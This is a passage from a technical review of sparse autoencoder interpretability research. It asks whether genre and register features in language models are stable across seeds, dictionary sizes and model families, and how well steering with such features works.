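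To test whether features in large dictionaries are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE represented each direction using about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. From only the descriptions of a feature's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The entries were also similar to the features of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

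But this second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may be information specific to Einstein that no combination of broader concepts can capture. The result shows that many features in large dictionaries have recognisable parts, but not whether those parts fully account for the features.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is canonical, meaning that none gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

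### Features that persist across sizes

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a fixed set of basic features after all, and that larger dictionaries recover more and more of it. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large set. They then prove that a well-trained dictionary must recover the most common ones, provided that its sparsity setting is right and that no two features always occur together. If $p_i$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers the feature whenever

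$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the features are numbered from the most to the least common and $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature has to be common enough compared with the total frequency of everything that does not fit in the dictionary. As $m$ grows, that total shrinks, so more features qualify and those that already did still do.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and a Llama-based model from Nvidia. These models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search, whereas the SAEs described so far in this section read a separate activation for each token. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. When features were matched by decoder direction with a threshold of 0.7, 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary for Gemini and 69% in the one for the Nvidia model had a match in every larger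 dictionary. Matching features by when they fired gave 60% and 66%.

This conflicts only partly with Leask and colleagues' result, because most of a small dictionary can survive while nearly all of a large one is new. About 70% of 4,096 features is roughly 2,900, or 2% of the features in the largest dictionary. Sparsity may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 dictionary is 128 times the size of their smallest, but the number of active features per token only rises from 35 to 44, which encourages features that combine several concepts. Peng and colleagues let that number rise from 32 to 128.

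Their example of a feature that vanishes and returns supports this explanation. They measured how well single features detected words starting with "a" (the parent category) and words starting with "ab", "ap" and so on (its children). The table shows how often the best feature for "a" in each of three Gemini dictionaries fired on four of these groups.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
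|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed the parent. The largest dictionary had room for separate features for the parent and its children. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared, so an overly tight sparsity budget was probably the main cause.

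A comparison of decoder directions would probably count the "a" feature as having survived, because the best "a" features in the 512 and 2,048 dictionaries both pointed mostly along the direction of the "a" feature in the largest one. But the feature in the 2,048 dictionary missed about three quarters of the words starting with "ab", a dip that the directions would not have revealed. Matching activations is the more relevant test for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector.

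It is uncertain how well these results carry over to genre features in a language model. An embedding has one vector per text, so a feature for a property of the whole text does not have to be among the few active on every token, which should make broad features easier to keep. But embeddings seem to represent topic more strongly than format, as Wettig and colleagues found when they clustered web pages. Two of the hierarchies that Peng and colleagues extracted fit this pattern, running from food to potatoes to hash browns and from music to jazz to John Coltrane. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* also reports that some features in embeddings recur across domains, and that features split as they do in language models.

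### The dictionary's own training data

Researchers can train an SAE on text that differs from the language model's training data, and their choice of text affects a large share of the features the SAE finds, though not all of them. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections. One pair divided the data by whether a dataset drew on Wikipedia, and another divided it at random. When they compared dictionaries from different collections, between 26% and 59% of features had a match. At most 15% matched for their baseline, principal components, which are the directions along which the data varies most.

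SAEs trained on a narrow collection of text capture more detail within its domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma-2 models on 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers.

Dictionaries trained on medical text explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance on such text than public general-purpose dictionaries of the same size. They also had features for clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas many of a general-purpose dictionary's features on the same text responded to common words such as "often", "a" and "an".

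For genre, the same approach could backfire. O'Neill and colleagues put all their texts into one uniform format so that the SAE would not use up features on the structure of the text. If every training text is an exam question, whatever marks a text as an exam question is nearly constant in the activations, so the decoder's offset $b^{\text{dec}}$ can supply it without any feature. An SAE trained only on contracts should therefore be better at distinguishing types of clause than at distinguishing contracts from other documents. To learn a contract feature, it needs other kinds of text in its training data.

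Kissane and colleagues, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied a direction involved in the chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B's refusals. An SAE trained on The Pile could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, while one trained on chat data did better. So when a dictionary has no feature for some kind of text, the reason may be a gap in the SAE's training data more than anything about the model.

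Rarity within a mixed collection has a similar effect. *Domain-specific SAEs* quotes an estimate from Templeton and colleagues that a dictionary needs around a billion working features before it has one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Patents are far more common than that in The Pile, but a narrow genre such as plant patents may not be.

Training text can also affect stability. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs agree better across seeds when they train on text the language model itself generated than when they train on outside text, which may contain material the model never learned to represent well.

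### What this implies for genre features

No published study appears to have tracked genre features across seeds or dictionary sizes, so any conclusion about whether they survive is inferred from results on features in general.

The main reason to expect these features to survive is that they are active often. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, common features were more likely to persist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise describes frequent features with a clear meaning as fairly stable across seeds. The invented patent feature used earlier to explain precision would be active on about 2.8% of all tokens, roughly six times the average rate for Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features.

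A feature that fires often won't necessarily appear in every run. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired most often tended to appear in every run, but many features found in only one run fired more often than typical shared ones. A common genre can also lack a feature that fires often. If the dictionary represents patents through separate features for claims, citations and technical phrases, each may be rare and depend on the seed, like the three legal features in Paulo and Belrose's examples.

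Genre features are broad, which probably makes them more vulnerable to a change in dictionary size than to a change in seed. Broad features are the ones that split, as the feature for mathematical text did. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a broad feature can return in a much larger dictionary if enough features are allowed to be active at once. However, they showed this for spelling, and a genre has less clear-cut subdivisions than the letters after "a".

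Register may also lack natural boundaries. Biber's first dimension, for example, is a continuous scale. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that when data lies on a circle, an SAE covers it with features that each fire on one arc, and that a larger dictionary uses more and shorter arcs. If a model represents formality as a continuous range, two runs could divide it at different points, and neither division would be wrong. The SAE could also use many features on this range, leaving fewer for rarer concepts.

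Groups of features may be more reliable than single ones. The space that unstable features cover was reproducible, so two dictionaries could contain the same information about legal text but divide it differently. A classifier that uses many features would then work about equally well on both, even if no single legal feature matched. For the same reason, the average direction that Kialy and colleagues used for steering might be easier to reproduce than any of the slang features behind it, though nobody has tested this.

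Linear probes mostly avoid this dependence on the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAE runs to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima where training can end. The usual loss for a linear probe, with a small penalty on its weights, has a single minimum, so retraining the probe on the same labelled texts gives the same direction whatever the seed, though the direction still depends on which texts are chosen.

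Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes on a mixed corpus, use one set of labelled texts to find the best patent feature in each, and measure that feature's precision and recall on another set. Comparing the features' activations on the same documents would show whether they detect the same thing. The topic controls described earlier would show whether the surviving features detect the genre or only its usual topics.

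## Whether the features recur across models

Researchers can compare two dictionaries for the same model by their decoder directions, but they can't do this for two different models. The residual stream has 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium, so the vectors for a patent feature in each model have different numbers of entries. Even when the sizes match, the axes of separately trained models do not correspond, because a rotated version of a model would behave identically.

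### Comparing features without comparing directions

Most studies compare when the features fire. They run the same text through both models, record the activation $a_i$ of feature $i$ in one and $b_j$ of feature $j$ in the other, and compute the Pearson correlation over all tokens:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each feature's mean and standard deviation. The best match for feature $i$ is the $j$ with the highest correlation. If the models split text into different tokens, researchers first have to line the tokens up. An algorithm from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this by grouping tokens into short stretches that contain the same text in both models.

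A high correlation between two features shows only that they agree on the test corpus. Suppose one model has a feature that fires on every token of a patent, and another model has a feature that fires on all technical prose, including engineering manuals. In a corpus of patents and forum posts, the two features would be indistinguishable because both would fire only on the patents. The table shows their correlation in three invented corpora.

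| Patents | Manuals | Forum posts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.67 |

Even the second corpus, which includes some manuals, would make the two features look nearly identical. A corpus for matching genre features needs a lot of text from each genre that the features might confuse.

Another approach compares the geometry of matched features. If the patent and contract features point in similar directions in one model while the recipe feature points elsewhere, researchers can check whether the matching features in the other model are arranged the same way. Rotating a model does not change the angles between its features, so this comparison is valid across models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that SAE feature spaces recur across models, especially in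 the middle layers. However, two models could arrange most of their features alike even if only one of them had a patent feature.

Researchers can also train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several models at once. Each feature then has a separate direction in each model, so researchers don't need to match features afterwards. However, the training may itself push the models' features to agree.

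### Two models that differ only in their seed

Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their one-layer model from a different seed and gave it its own dictionary. They compared the two dictionaries on about 41 million tokens. The Arabic script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its best match in the second model. The corresponding figures were 0.92 for Hebrew, 0.92 for DNA sequences and 0.85 for base64.

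Contracts and forum posts are harder to recognise than these four kinds of text, so the median for all features, 0.72, is probably a better guide to how well a genre feature would match. The median for neurons was only 0.46.

Bricken and colleagues found that features that fire together in the two models usually help with the same predictions, judging by each feature's effect on the token that actually came next. The features' effects on the logits of the whole vocabulary can still differ. The features for "pone", the journal abbreviation, have a correlation of 0.98 between the two models, but their effects on these logits are negatively correlated. In both models the feature strongly raises only the logit of the full stop, which is the right prediction. Its effects on other tokens are small and seem to be mostly noise, but there are so many of these tokens that they dominate the correlation.

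### Neurons shared by five GPT-2 models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that recur across models. They ran 100 million tokens of The Pile through five GPT-2 medium models trained with different seeds. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four.

Some correlation is to be expected even without a matching neuron, since many neurons carry a little information about broad properties such as language. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of the other models' neurons, and subtracted the best correlation they got this way:

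$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $m$ runs over the other four models and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. This test is strict for context neurons. If a neuron for non-English text has a match at 0.9 but random mixtures reach 0.5, its excess is 0.4, so it doesn't count.

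Some context neurons passed anyway. One is active only on medical text, such as PubMed abstracts. Gurnee and colleagues show 30 more that respond to particular parts of The Pile, many of which are active on any non-English text. The GPT-2 models were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and not on The Pile, so the medical neuron probably responds to medical writing in general rather than to PubMed as a source. It could be detecting either the subject or the register. Other universal neurons clearly respond to topic, such as places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

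A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them. For universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by about 0.1 on average.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly raised the loss. These results cover universal neurons of every kind and may not hold for context neurons, since the most common kind in the 2024 study responds to a single word or part of a word.

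### Features across architectures

Two models could represent the same property with different combinations of neurons, so they may have more in common than the low share of universal neurons suggests. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features instead of neurons, using Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba has no attention and carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on The Pile and used the same tokenizer.

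The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the most correlated Mamba feature in any layer, using a million tokens of web text. They then repeated the search with a Pythia model from another seed, and with new SAEs for the original Pythia model.

| What changed | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Seed of the SAE only | 0.81 |
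| Seed of the language model | 0.76 |
| Architecture (Pythia to Mamba) | 0.74 |

The average for Mamba is 0.26 short of a perfect match, but 0.19 of that shortfall appears when only the SAE is retrained. Changing the architecture adds just 0.02 to the effect of changing the model's seed. The results were similar for RWKV, which also lacks standard attention.

However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two such features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. A genre feature would probably have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.8 too.

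The simple features may also make the models look more alike than they are. Even two models with random parameters, like those Heap and colleagues studied, would presumably match well on single-token features if they shared a tokenizer.

### One dictionary for four model families

Models from different developers usually differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same numbered list of features.

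For each stretch of text, the method scales the four models' feature activations to a common size, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the largest totals:

$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

where $a_m$ is model $m$'s list of feature activations. Half the time, one randomly chosen model determines the 128 features alone, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. The loss penalises errors when each model's features reconstruct its own activations, and also when they reconstruct those of the other three.

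The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a separate SAE for each model. When each model selected its features alone, the median correlation between models was about 0.79, or 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched afterwards. This puts separate SAEs at about 0.44, well below the 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba. Part of this gap may come from the models' different training data and tokenizers, and part from the method, since Wang and colleagues searched every layer for a match and reported a mean rather than a median.

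Training rewards agreement between the models, so the correlations alone do not show that the models would have learned the same features independently. The features' labels are better evidence because training did not optimise them. Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 features four times, each time using the strongest examples from only one model. For 88 features, all four labels described the same concept. But most of the 90 came from a pool the researchers had selected partly for high correlations, and only 15 concerned topics or patterns of discourse.

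The shared feature closest to register is a hedging feature, which fires on words such as "perhaps" and on phrases with "may". The researchers found it by comparing matched pairs of texts, and required the difference to have the same sign in all four models. Hedges are on the involved side of Biber's first dimension, so this feature detects one component of a register. The label fits imperfectly, since the strongest examples in two of the models include a sentence without a hedge, about where 70% of cases occurred. Other shared features have labels such as "ALL-CAPS style", "religious discourse" and "war reporting", and the last two could be either topics or genres.

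All the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. On Wikipedia, the median correlation fell to 0.72, and the median number of examples shared among the models' 50 strongest for each feature fell from about 32 to 21. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes from the models, not the training text. This seems right for most features, but both corpora consist largely of expository prose, so, as in the example of patents and manuals, neither could separate a feature for explanatory writing from one for formal writing in general.

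The features' effects also differ somewhat between models. For each feature, the researchers compared the 30 tokens it promoted most in each model. The median overlap was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. Actual agreement is probably higher, because a feature can promote the same concept in different languages. For example, a geology feature promoted English words in Gemma-3 and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

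*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) mapped four models' activations into a common space, then trained a single SAE there. On the same input, any two models shared about 24 of the 32 active features. This was also true of pairs that included OLMo, whose activations the SAE had not trained on. The two features the paper describes in detail respond to numbers and nationalities, so they concern particular words rather than kinds of text.

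### Base and chat versions of one model

A chat model starts out as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and developers then fine-tune it on conversations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B at a middle layer. Their crosscoder gives each feature $j$ a single activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions:

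$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature is useful in only one of the models, its direction in the other should shrink towards zero. The researchers measured this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

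A value of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Features above 0.9 counted as chat-only. A crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty produced 3,176 of these, but most were also present in the base model.

The crosscoder's penalty on vector length can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and should contribute a vector of length $c$. The crosscoder chooses a length $d$ to minimise $(c-d)^2 + \lambda d$, which gives $d = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a signal of length 2 in the chat model gets a vector of length 1.5, while a signal of length 0.5 in the base model gets a vector of length zero. The base model then appears to lack the feature, although it has the same signal at a quarter of the strength. For example, a base model that represents polite explanatory prose weakly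 could appear not to represent it at all.

The crosscoder can also represent one shared concept twice, with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. To detect both errors, they measured how well each chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most chat-only features passed this test in a second crosscoder, which has no penalty on the length of the directions and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch.

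The chat-only features in the second crosscoder mostly concern what the user wants and how the assistant should respond. They include features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, jokes, requests to summarise or rewrite a text, and the length of the requested answer. One feature reached an activation of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Both questions are informal and use the same chat format, so register and format can't explain the difference. The feature apparently responds to questions about the model itself.

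Chat training may not have created these features. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different places. They also looked only briefly at the features that both versions of the model share.

Ognev and colleagues provide some evidence that the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B keeps the base model's features. After training their dictionary on the four base models, they froze it and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the tuned model. With these, the dictionary reconstructed the tuned model's activations as well as a dedicated SAE did, and the features' activations correlated with those of the base models at about 0.79. But the text was still educational web pages, so this shows little about how the model represents conversations. A dictionary trained on such pages may lack features for chat, as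 Kissane and colleagues found for the direction involved in refusals.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared several methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Standard crosscoders without the length penalty found a relevant feature in four or five of the models, depending on how many features could be active, and a modified version found one in all ten. So if a crosscoder finds no new feature after a developer trains a model on one company's house style, the training may still have created one.

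### Formatting tokens and conversational register

Chat models receive conversations with special template tokens that mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. In Gemma-2-2B, 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on these tokens. Some of these features may carry information about the message rather than the chat format, because models seem to gather information about a conversation at template tokens. For example, a feature could fire on the token that opens the assistant's turn only when the user has asked for something harmful.

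A feature for conversational register should instead fire on the words of a casual exchange, with or without template tokens. Researchers could distinguish it from a formatting feature by presenting a casual conversation and a formal one, each in the chat format and again as dialogue in a story. A formatting feature would fire on both conversations in the chat format and on neither in the story, while a register feature would fire on the casual conversation in both versions.

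Base models can have features for chat text without any chat training. For example, Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model has features for IRC logs, though these too may respond to layout. An assistant's voice is harder to isolate because the assistant's text always follows the token that opens its turn. Lubana and colleagues' separation of user and assistant text has the same problem.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on template tokens. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, which shifted its predictions from normal more than three times as much over the first few tokens of a response as over the whole response. Adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features removed 50% of the early difference, compared with 6% for the other half.

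They then used the chat model's own activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, which worked at least as well as adding the better half of the features. Much of what distinguishes the chat model's responses therefore passes through the template tokens. That could include both the assistant's tone and its decision whether to refuse, which the experiment does not separate.

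### Direct matches and similar descriptions

Direct comparisons have matched these kinds of text across models:

| Kind of text | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Hebrew script, DNA, base64, *PLOS ONE* citations | Two one-layer models | Correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Medical text, non-English text | Five GPT-2 models | Universal neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) |
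| Hedging, text in capitals, religious and war writing | Four model families | Features in a shared dictionary (Ognev and colleagues) |

Most of these features respond to scripts, data formats, topics or single traits of a register. The medical neurons come closest to representing a genre, but nobody has shown whether they respond to the genre of medical writing or to its subject.

Other matches are based on what the units seem to respond to, not on a comparison of their activations on the same text. Bricken and colleagues note that their features for hexadecimal code and text in capitals resemble neurons in earlier one-layer models, and that their French feature resembles the French neuron from the 2023 study of context neurons.

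The evidence in the earlier sections for patents, legal prose and slang is also of this kind. For example, Pythia's patent neuron is active throughout a patent, while a dictionary feature for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." may fire only a few times in a document. Their activations would have a low correlation even though both could reasonably be labelled "patents".

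## Effects on predicted style and format

Pythia's patent neuron is active throughout US patents, but it would take separate tests to show that the neuron is necessary for predicting "embodiment" and that switching it on would make the model write in the style of a patent.

| Claim | Test | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to patents | Compare its activations on patents and other text | Topic, source or layout could cause the difference |
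| The model uses the feature to predict patent text | Ablate the feature and measure the loss on patents | Other features may carry the same signal and hide its role |
| Adding the feature makes the model write patent-like text | Steer with the feature and examine the output | The feature may never be that active in normal use |

Ablating a feature with decoder direction $d$ and activation $f$ on a token subtracts $fd$ from the residual stream, which removes the feature's contribution to a text on which it was already active. Steering usually adds the feature to a text on which it was inactive, often at several times its normal strength. A feature can therefore show the expected effect under one intervention but not the other.

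Few of the neurons and features in earlier sections have passed all three tests. The French neuron passed the first two, since ablating it raised the small model's loss on French text by 8%. Kialy and colleagues' slang features passed the first and third, but nobody has ablated them. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features had clear labels, but removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did.

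### From a decoder direction to word probabilities

Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, as Kialy and colleagues did for slang, gives a quick estimate of its effect on the output. If no later layer responded to the feature, and ignoring normalisation, it would change the logit of a token $w$ with output vector $v_w$ by

$$\Delta u_w = f\,(d \cdot v_w)$$

Suppose a contract feature adds 2 to the logit of "shall" and leaves every other logit alone. This multiplies the odds of "shall" by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so a probability of 1% becomes

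$$\frac{0.01\,e^2}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^2} \approx \frac{0.074}{1.064} \approx 7\%$$

The same addition would raise a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 0.001% to only about 0.007%. So a feature can strongly favour a word that still almost never appears, because the rest of the sentence makes it very unlikely.

A genre feature would probably raise the probability of many words at once. Suppose it adds 2 to the logits of "shall", which had a probability of 1%, and of other legal words, which together had a probability of 9%. The probability of "shall" then rises to only 4.5%, but the total for legal words rises from 10% to 45%.

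This direct readout leaves out everything that later layers do with the added vector. For a small change, the full effect on the logit is approximately

$$\Delta u_w \approx f\,(v_w \cdot J d)$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the final stream responds to a small change at the feature's layer. The direct readout assumes that $J$ changes nothing. In practice, later layers could cancel the effect. After "the parties may", for example, they should keep "shall" unlikely however active the contract feature is. They could also add effects that the readout does not show, as when Quirke and colleagues' German neuron enabled later neurons to continue common German sequences. And attention can carry the vector to later tokens, where it affects words that the readout at the original token says nothing about.

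### Steering toward Arabic script and base64

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model. Because it has no later layers, its features affect the logits almost linearly. The Arabic script feature's effect on the logits is near zero for most tokens and much higher for a small group, made up of Arabic characters and the byte tokens that build them.

Bricken and colleagues point out that this could still exaggerate the feature's role. The values might be too small to matter, or the feature might fire only where other features make Arabic very unlikely. So they also ablated the feature throughout passages that contained Arabic. The model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share.

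In a steering test, a model was given the numbers from 1 to 10 to continue while its Arabic script feature was held at its highest observed value. It produced Arabic script instead of more numbers. Activating the base64 feature likewise made it produce base64.

The two readouts look different, though. A token either belongs to Arabic script or doesn't, but many base64 tokens also occur in ordinary text. For instance, "fr" is a common abbreviation for French, so the model may already give it a fairly high probability. Genres are more like base64, because nearly every word in a contract also occurs elsewhere.

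These tests also help with the problem of features that get convincing labels even in random models. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the model uses them afterwards, so any sensible effect a feature has on the output must come from the model. In a broader check, Claude was given a description of the texts that activate a feature and had to pick out the tokens the feature promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

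In this model, the text a feature responds to is a fairly good guide to the text it promotes. But Arabic is a script and base64 is a data format, so steering toward them is easy to recognise. Neither result shows that a feature can make English prose more formal or structure it like a contract.

### Features that track input and features that change output

In deeper models, a feature that activates on a word may not make the model produce it. To measure the two roles separately, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*) took 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and used the direct readout to list the 20 tokens each feature promotes most.

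A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list. To measure the output score, Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature's activation by ten times that of the strongest feature present. The output score is roughly how much this raises the probability of whichever listed token ranks highest afterwards.

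Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. In the middle layers, both scores were low.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and the top five tokens in its readout are all forms of "primary". When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering worked better with a feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair". At moderate strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at high strength it only repeated "hair".

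The "primary" feature shows how the direct readout can mislead. Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict the next token, so in the readout an early feature that records the current word looks the same as one that promotes that word next. The two differ only in how later layers process them. Similarly, a feature that detects the opening of a contract might make the model write what usually follows the opening, rather than a contract from the beginning.

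These scores are less informative for genre. Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mostly in the middle layers, where both scores are low. A contract feature that fires on every token of a contract would have a low input score because most of those tokens are ordinary words that it does not promote. The feature could also change sentence length or layout without making any of its 20 top tokens much more likely.

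Arad and colleagues then tested whether output scores predict successful steering. They had the model continue 50 prompts by up to 20 tokens each and counted how many of those tokens were on the feature's list. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size averaged about the same as all features. Keeping only features from later layers gave an average of about 0.8, so layer choice alone doesn't account for the gain.

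To limit damage to fluency, they chose the steering strength with the best ratio of listed tokens to perplexity, as measured by Gemma-2-9B. They also excluded strengths that produced more than three listed tokens on average. Still, the output score and the steering test count the same 20 tokens, so they are bound to agree somewhat.

AxBench provides a more independent test. In this benchmark, a language model rates how well the steered text expresses a concept, how fluent it is and whether it follows the instructions. The table shows the average scores for two layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Higher scores are better.

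| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering features improves steering two- to threefold, which is correct relative to AxBench's figures. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods were tested on all the concepts. Asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well as steering with the best features.

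*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing features only by how well their activations match the target behaviour is not the best way to steer. It reports that features whose directions resemble a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so including the fragments of a split feature may help. Kialy and colleagues chose their slang features by activation, so their formality vector could probably be improved.

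### Predicting effects from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) try to infer a feature's role from the SAE's and the model's weights, without running any text. They compare the feature's encoder vector with the model's input vectors to see which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction with the output vectors to see which tokens it should promote.

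A feature counts as semantic if its ten top tokens are spelled similarly and have similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By the decoder test, about a quarter of features in the two Gemma-2 models were semantic on average. The share was high in the early and late layers and lower in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output vectors, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. By the encoder test, Llama had many semantic features in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

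The pattern in Llama fits Arad and colleagues' finding that early features track the input and late features change the output. The early peak in Gemma is probably misleading, because it includes features like the one for "primary".

To check these predictions, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most. They compared each one with a control, a feature that failed their criteria but fired at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2. Effects on ordinary text would usually be smaller, since the features would be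 less active.

The criteria would exclude many useful genre features. A feature that promoted "shall", "hereby" and "party" would fail because the words are not spelled alike, while one that promoted "http", "HTTP" and "https" would pass. Failing to qualify as semantic is therefore not evidence that a feature has no effect on style.

Liu and Deng also measure how much a feature's direction affects attention in the next layer, both what a token attends to and how much attention it receives. This effect was greatest in the middle layers, where few features promote a clear group of tokens. A contract feature could work this way, for example by making the model attend to earlier mentions of the parties' names before it writes one, and the direct readout would not show this.

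### Measuring style and fluency together

Comparing steering methods is difficult because they differ in what else they change. In Arad and colleagues' method, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activation, so the model loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, even at a steering strength of zero. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a version that adds the missing part $e$ back:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{steered}} = \hat{x}(z_{\text{changed}}) + e$$

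where $z_{\text{changed}}$ is the list of feature activations after the intervention. With this correction, only the chosen feature changes. Without it, some of the loss of fluency could come from imperfect reconstruction rather than from steering.

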